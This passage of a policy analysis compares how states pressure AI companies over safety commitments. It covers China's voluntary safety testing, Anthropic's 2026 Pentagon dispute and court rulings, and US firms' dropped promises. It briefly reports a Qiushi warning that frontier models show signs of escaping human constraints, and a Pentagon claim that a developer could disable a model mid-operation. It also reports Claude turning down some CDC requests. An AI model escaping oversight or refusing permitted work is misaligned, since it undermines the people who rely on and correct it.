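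State pressure could explain the silence if companies feared that officials would react badly to news of dangerous models. Experts cited by DIGITIMES say that Beijing's vigilance about AI threats leads Chinese companies to keep risk information to themselves. American developers publish risk reports partly to raise money. Such fear is hard to rule out because it leaves little evidence. But CAICT had been asking companies for more information, and Concordia AI, working from Beijing, has published unflattering results without any known punishment. There is no public evidence that an official told a developer to drop a safety promise.

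Competition and scarce resources explain the missing tests more convincingly. The nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count released about 95 models each in under six years, and testing every one thoroughly would have slowed them down. Testing also uses computing power, which American export controls make harder to get. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that these limits are real, though Chinese companies are adapting to them. Expertise may also be scarce inside companies. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, but most of the research groups are at universities.

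Money doesn't explain everything, however. Alibaba is one of China's richest technology companies and had no published framework, and xAI failed despite raising billions of dollars. Writing a framework costs very little compared with training a leading model.

The best explanation for the missing documents is that Chinese officials did not insist on them. Developers produced the political reliability figures required for registration, but safety testing was voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to sign up for its first safety assessments of 2026. A CAICT report discussed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* acknowledged that people could lose control of advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

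Western companies also respond to official demand. The summer index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Chinese companies can do better where Chinese law is stricter. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, found that compulsory content labelling and incident reporting made them more accountable than Western companies on some indicators. The reviewers in 2026 were less impressed and called leaving the most extreme dangers entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

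DeepSeek's ethics committee also fits this explanation. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies required companies to set up such committees. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, the minimum under China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews. But no known rule required DeepSeek to commission a critical evaluation or set conditions for releasing weights. The company had also raised a lot of money since June, so it could afford more safety work than before.

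### Beijing as an enforcer of safety

A state that can punish companies at will could make them keep their safety promises, and Chinese leaders have talked about AI risk more and more. In February 2025 Xi Jinping described AI safety as part of national security at a Politburo study session, and a revised national emergency plan listed AI among the risks to monitor. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time.

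Two statements from November 2026 went further. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

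Companies and agencies read Qiushi for signs of what the leaders want, though its essays are not rules. According to Zhang, Chinese agencies compete to act once the leaders show concern. Some have already started to act. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes a new working group on AI safety standards, led by the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group's vice-chairs include an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reports that the authorities had started building a benchmark, though for more familiar problems such as data leaks and false answers.

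So far this is mostly preparation. No Chinese regulator is known to have punished a developer for ignoring a catastrophic risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains that authority over AI is spread across many ministries and agencies, and that those with the power to act often cannot evaluate a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that the immediate priority of China's leaders was innovation and economic growth.

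A 2026 study cited by Human Rights in China found that political reliability plays a growing part in China's technical standards, so officials may also put it ahead of these dangers. An agency that wants to look strict could punish a firm for its chatbot's remarks about Xi, which are easy to find, and overlook the firm's weak test for biological weapons.

Even if the state enforced safety promises with determination, they would last only as long as its leaders cared about them. The earlier model can be reversed to cover a promise that the state wants a company to keep. Suppose skipping a safety measure would gain a company 100, and the penalty for being caught is 1,000. If the chance of punishment is 30%, the expected penalty is 300 and the company keeps its promise. If the leaders shift their attention to growth and the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty is 50 and breaking the promise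 becomes profitable. The company's customers and competitors could not count on a court to enforce it.

The leaders' interest in AI safety has changed quickly. CAICT's report, which ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, appeared about a year before the Qiushi essay. Their interest could fall again just as fast if officials decided that safety rules were helping American developers pull ahead. Officials might ask a company to break its promise, for example by releasing a powerful open model that would take customers from American rivals. To keep its promise, DeepSeek would then need its ethics committee to refuse a request from the state, which requires the committee to exist.

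The promised legislation could make enforcement steadier, because it would give agencies published duties to work from and let companies know what to expect. But China already had an antitrust law during the years when regulators ignored the internet companies' mergers. A safety law would bind developers when officials chose to apply it, but would do little to stop officials from granting exceptions.

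## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the US courts in 2026

Researchers often use two indices to compare how well courts and legislatures restrain governments. One, from the World Justice Project, a nonprofit in Washington, scores countries from 0 to 1 on eight aspects of the rule of law, including constraints on government powers, corruption, fundamental rights, public order and the courts. The project surveys households, local lawyers and other experts. In the 2023 edition, the United States scored 0.70, China 0.47 and Russia 0.44. The American score fell to 0.68 in the 2025 edition, which ranked the country 27th of 143.

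V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions. Its Liberal Democracy Index, also from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the power of courts and legislatures over the executive. China and Russia score below 0.1. The United States scored 0.75 for 2024 and about 0.57 for 2025. In March 2026, for the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem no longer classed it as a liberal democracy.

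Both indices have weaknesses. Good marks for public order raise China's World Justice Project score, but the country ranks among the lowest for constraints on government powers, which matter more to a company facing an official's demand. V-Dem depends heavily on expert opinion. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that countable measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little democratic decline worldwide, and that experts might have become gloomier. V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss subtler damage.

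A national average also can't show what happens when a single company refuses a military demand. Anthropic refused one in February 2026, and the dispute produced a detailed public record.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

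Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written before AI made it so easy to combine information about people. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth,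 the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered the Pentagon to include the term in all its contracts for AI services.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was mostly about who would decide how Claude could be used.

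Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers defence systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

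Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in that period. Hegseth then said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with it.

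Several agencies obeyed within hours. A State Department message gave "per POTUS" (the president) as the reason for cancelling everything. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the following day. That same morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

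Hegseth relied on two laws that allow the Pentagon to exclude risky technology suppliers. The laws define the risk differently and send disputes to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 defence law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
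| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available; explanation to Congress | The same written finding; notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which urgency can delay |
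| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 law as rarely used and points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

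The two courts also disagreed about what should happen while the cases continued. On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly. It also accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

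### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling went against the government on nearly every claim. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI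 model whose workings are opaque. This left the claim that Anthropic could not be trusted, which the memo based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could win by proving that it would have done the same regardless of the speech. It argued that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused silently.

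Judge Lin of the Northern District of California rejected this. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern in the two years the restrictions had been in place, and Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute became public. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a company an "adversary" that might commit sabotage. She found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, apart from boilerplate statements that none would work.

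Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

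Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 law. They relied on three facts. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. And a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what it needed.

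The majority reads the statute as covering what a supplier does to its product, whatever the reason. A company that trains a model to refuse certain orders on principle can therefore create the same legal risk as a saboteur, because either way the system may fail when soldiers need it. The text gives this reading some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law says "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious changes, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats that worried it.

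The two courts also gave different weight to Claude's past refusals. Lin discussed one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Claude turned down some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These incidents could reasonably worry a commander, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation.

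The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when he rejected the contract term. The judges discounted Hegseth's insults because his post also complained at length about that refusal.

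They also rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, after it had sued. The law allows such a delay when national security urgently requires it, but that urgency is hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out and an email about a nearly finished deal.

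Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide whether it had violated free speech. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson and Joe Biden appointed Lin. Party may have influenced the results, but both Lin and Henderson, a Republican appointee, found that the Pentagon had broken the law.

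On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

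The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the wider ban.

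### A buyer's choice or a punishment

Part of the government's case is hard to dispute. Nobody has a right to sell to the military on terms the military dislikes, as Lin said. Voters can remove a president who misuses weapons, but not the chief executive of an AI company. The appeals court majority made a similar point, writing that the president and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Congress could ban autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and a company that does so by contract is making public policy without a mandate.

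There is also a practical worry that an officer might not have time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had indicated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and had filed a brief supporting the government.

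These arguments justify ending the contract. They also partly justify banning Claude from contractors' military work, because the Pentagon could otherwise face the same restrictions in systems it buys from other companies. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. But the arguments do not justify making a housing finance regulator stop using Claude, or barring a company that sells boots to the army from buying AI services from Anthropic. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose that ban on companies, but it never withdrew his order.

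The timing that both courts relied on is weaker evidence of motive than either suggests. Amodei refused the contract term and made his public criticism in the same statement, so the government would have acted on 27 February whether it was angry about the term or the publicity. The breadth of the measures and the wording of the memo are better evidence, and both point towards punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law, so it did not have to justify the wider measures.

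The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still matter more to AI safety than Lin's. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests. If a principled refusal can count as a supply-chain risk, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has to consider whether each safeguard might be used to exclude it. Officials now have a wide choice of grounds for exclusion, although the judges relied on a particular history of disputes with Anthropic, and the Pentagon is unlikely to object when a model refuses to help with nerve gas. CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know which activities could count as a supply-chain risk.

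### What refusal cost, and who kept using Claude

The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. The company made this forecast for a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut it. Even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value, far more damage than the government would have done by simply switching suppliers.

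Some of the harm to Anthropic came before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about their association with it. Law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their ties, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Much of the defence contractors' caution went beyond what the law required. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The department also said that the designation before Lin did not stop them from using Claude, under a general licence, as a tool to write software for a national security system. Contractors who had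 already dropped Claude for such work were complying in anticipation, after reading a social media post that the government's lawyers would not defend.

The injunction limited the damage. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown since the spring and that its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin answered that this was to be expected after a court had suspended the measures. In the earlier model's terms, early relief prevented much of the loss that a later victory might not have recovered.

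Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted to use more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the budget office began preparing rules for agencies to use it. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started deploying it, according to press reports cited by the Northern District of California.

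This is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. The phase-out period explains why agencies kept using the Claude models they already had, but not why they would adopt a new one. The government might answer that looking for software flaws is safer than choosing targets, or that officials disagreed with one another, but it gave Lin no evidence for either explanation.

The government's interest in Mythos also suggests that Anthropic was able to refuse because it had something officials wanted. But the Pentagon was already looking for alternatives. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

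Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the pressure, in the same month that it removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore keep one promise while giving up another. But the restrictions protect fewer people than before, because they apply only where Claude is in use, and a Pentagon that has moved to another supplier is no longer bound by them.

### Compared with Russia and China

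Officials in Russia, China and the United States have punished companies for keeping policies the state disliked, and have justified at least some of the pressure on security grounds. The cases differ mainly in what the companies could do next.

Anthropic could find out why the government had acted. Hegseth announced his reasons, and the lawsuit forced the Pentagon to produce the memo, which it filed on the court's public docket. Chinese regulators never published the details of their national security case against Didi. In Moscow, agents came to the door of Google's top executive to tell her what the state wanted. Because the US government's reasons were public, Lin could compare them with the evidence and see how they changed from one filing to the next.

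A court also ruled against the state on a matter that the president had called a question of national security. Nothing comparable happened in any of the Russian or Chinese cases. Russian courts fined Telegram and ordered it blocked, and Alibaba and Didi accepted their fines without contesting them. The American government largely obeyed the ruling. It appealed against the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency order to lift it, and it said it had left Anthropic's contracts in place.

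No one seized Anthropic's shares, placed a director on its board or stopped Amodei from travelling. The president's threat of criminal consequences came closest to Russian methods, but no charges are known to have followed. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the government would have taken control of the product without changing who owned the company, much as a state can with a golden share.

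Others could also support Anthropic openly, and employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military leaders and 149 former judges filed briefs on its side. At Yandex in 2022, by contrast, even a private call about the headlines had seemed dangerous. In the American case, though, the trade associations told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment. At a hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

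The American case most resembles those in Russia and China in how the punishment began. The president and Hegseth announced it on social media before anyone had written the required findings, and agencies hurried to comply. Michael's memo then supplied reasons for a decision already made. Chinese agencies acted similarly after the country's leaders showed their displeasure with Ant and Alibaba. The American measures also went well beyond the original dispute and affected companies that had no part in it.

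Delay helped the state as well. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction and six months for Lin's final ruling. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide a case it had agreed to expedite, and the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. A company with less money, or one that made most of its sales to the Pentagon, might have given in within weeks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

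The D.C. Circuit's deference recalls Fraenkel's account of courts that stepped aside once officials had declared a matter political. The comparison is limited because American judges heard the case, demanded evidence and published a dissent, and Congress can rewrite the statute. Still, a court that asks only whether the Pentagon had support for its fears, and ignores the supplier's motives, will seldom find a reason to stop the Pentagon. An American developer can expect a real hearing if the government punishes it for a safety policy, but it has less reason to expect to win once the government has framed the dispute as a risk to military systems.

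## What other US promises were dropped, and why

Anthropic kept two restrictions under heavy government pressure, but American technology companies have dropped or narrowed several other promises since the start of 2025. Companies rarely admit to acting out of fear, so the causes must be inferred from what happened and when. A specific demand just before the change suggests direct pressure. If officials had made threats but no specific demand, the company may have complied before being asked. Competition is more likely when rivals had already made the same change. A sincere change of view is most plausible when someone inside the company argued for it before any pressure began.

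| Change | Likeliest main cause | Main evidence | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ends outside fact-checking in the US, January 2025 | Anticipation | Earlier threats from Trump, but no known demand | Change of view |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | Competition | Rivals were already working with the military | Anticipation |
| Apple removes ICEBlock, October 2025 | Direct pressure | Public demand from the attorney general | Safety concerns |
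| Anthropic ends its pause commitment, February 2026 | Competition and a change of view | Its stated reasons; a year of internal argument | Government pressure |
| Google accepts "all lawful use", April 2026 | Competition for contracts | Rivals had already signed | Fear of Anthropic's treatment |

### Apple and ICEBlock

ICEBlock let iPhone users share sightings of immigration officers. Apple reviewed and approved the app in April 2025, according to Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026). On 24 September a gunman attacked an immigration office in Dallas, and two detainees died. Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps on 2 and 3 October, and Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said publicly that she had demanded ICEBlock's removal.

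Apple said it removed ICEBlock from the App Store because of information from law enforcement about safety risks (Tsai, 2025, *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*). A year later, it gave a member of Congress much the same explanation (AppleInsider, 2026, *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker*). *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the safety concerns included some raised by the Trump administration.

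Safety may have been part of the reason. Officials said the Dallas gunman had looked up apps that tracked immigration agents. Tsai points out that Apple doesn't allow apps that report drink-driving checkpoints, and that it removed a police-tracking map from its Hong Kong store in 2019. But safety does not easily explain why Apple also removed Eyes Up, which archived videos of immigration operations and did not alert users to officers' current locations.

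In Russia, Apple left the Smart Voting app up for four weeks and removed it only after agents threatened its representative. It removed ICEBlock much faster, although nobody is known to have threatened its staff. Apple may simply have agreed with Bondi, but it also needed the government's goodwill. Two months earlier, it had promised another $100 billion of investment in the United States while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips.

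Apple did not challenge the demand in court. The creator of Eyes Up sued the government, and a judge found that the government's demands had probably violated the creator's right to free speech. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports that the government settled in November 2026, more than a year after the removal. A ruling against officials doesn't by itself force Apple to carry an app, so a user or developer who wins against the government may still depend on Apple's willingness to apply its own rules.

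Google removed a similar app, Red Dot, from its store that October. It said the Justice Department had not contacted it about ICEBlock. Google may have seen what happened to Apple and complied before being asked, or it may have made the same judgement about safety.

### Favours and bargains

Apple also depended on Bondi's department for protection from a 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. After that date, companies that distributed or hosted the app faced fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

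Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law. The department sent letters to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies, assuring them they would face no penalty for carrying TikTok. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores in February 2025. Later letters, signed by Attorney General Pam Bondi, said the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims. The public did not see any of the letters until July.

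Prosecutors often decline to enforce a law, but they seldom promise particular companies immunity from one that the Supreme Court has just upheld. The companies couldn't be sure the promise would last, because a future attorney general might argue that Bondi had no power to waive the penalties. This gave Apple and Google a reason to stay on good terms with the administration. Bondi had signed some of the letters that protected Apple, and she later demanded ICEBlock's removal. No evidence has emerged that anyone linked the letters to the demand.

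The government has also made individual bargains with chip companies. On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion in grants that Washington had already awarded but not yet paid, and Tan kept his job.

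The US government's stake in Intel carries no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. So on paper, it gives the state less control than China's 1% stake in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary. The deal had a reasonable public purpose, and some of Trump's opponents, including Senator Bernie Sanders, agreed that taxpayers should get something back for subsidising a company. But the government could have made a rule attaching the same condition to every large grant. Instead, it negotiated with Intel alone after the president had attacked the company's chief executive by name.

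In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 AI chip to China without a licence. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The arrangement raised legal doubts because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids licence fees. It also weakened the security argument for the controls, since Nvidia's payments do not reduce the danger of a chip that helps the Chinese army.

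None of these bargains required a company to drop a safety promise. They matter because a government that grants favours company by company can withdraw them from any one company. An AI developer that needs an export licence, a subsidy or permission to build a data centre may hesitate to refuse an unrelated government request, even if no official links that request to the favour.

### Meta's change before the inauguration

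Meta ended its American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025, 13 days before Trump took office. The programme had paid outside organisations to check posts since 2016. Meta also relaxed its rules on what users could say about immigration and gender. In a 2024 book, Trump had threatened Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with life in prison if he interfered in the election. Trump said "probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats.

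Zuckerberg may also have changed his mind. In August 2024, before the election, he complained that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, and said he regretted not resisting more openly. His views could explain why Meta wanted looser rules, but not why it acted during those two weeks. He called the election a "cultural tipping point", which fits both a change of view and a wish to please the winner.

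### What the Pentagon contracts allow

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified military work on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. However, the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". How much the red lines restrict that use depends on the wording that follows.

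The clause on weapons adds little to existing law. It bars the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, along with testing and review, but does not ban the weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive.

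OpenAI argues that the contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it signed, even if those later change. The contract supports this most clearly for the testing requirement, because it cites the directive by date. The clause on human control gives no date for the rules it relies on, so the government's lawyers might read it differently.

The surveillance terms became stricter on 2 March, three days after the deal. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and referred to existing law. The amendment bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial suppliers. This appears to go beyond existing law, which often lets agencies buy data they would need a warrant to collect themselves. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use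 the service without a new agreement. But the ban covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so Americans' data could still appear in a search aimed at foreigners.

OpenAI relies at least as much on technical control. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps full discretion over the filters and other safeguards, and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the contract doesn't cover. That is a substantial obstacle, though a drone with a reliable connection might take instructions from a server. Anthropic's contract had broader prohibitions, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so OpenAI's narrower limits may be easier to enforce.

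The Pentagon has an interest in weakening such safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records showing that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). A developer could satisfy such a request by training a model to refuse less often, without changing its published red lines.

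Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon in late April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that the deal allows "all lawful use" and that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google said it still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the company had no power to veto any use and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

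On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI. Together with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which had bought xAI), this made seven companies. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* says that all seven accepted "lawful operational use" without the limits Anthropic had wanted. That claim is too broad for OpenAI, which has published contract terms on the two subjects those limits covered.

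| Company | Permitted use | Known limits beyond existing law | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Broad, with two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trained the model but could not monitor its use |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate monitoring of Americans with purchased data; cloud only; no intelligence agencies without a new deal | OpenAI |
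| Google | "All lawful use" (reported) | None reported as binding | Google, which must adjust them on request (reported) |
| Other five | "Lawful operational use" (reported) | None known | Not public |

Competition explains these terms better than a threat against each company, since OpenAI and Google had a chance to win work that Anthropic was losing. But both companies also negotiated after seeing what could happen to a company that refused. OpenAI said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies, asked that its rivals be offered the same terms, and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. This would be unusual for a company that only wanted a competitor's business.

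### When rivals accept what one company refuses

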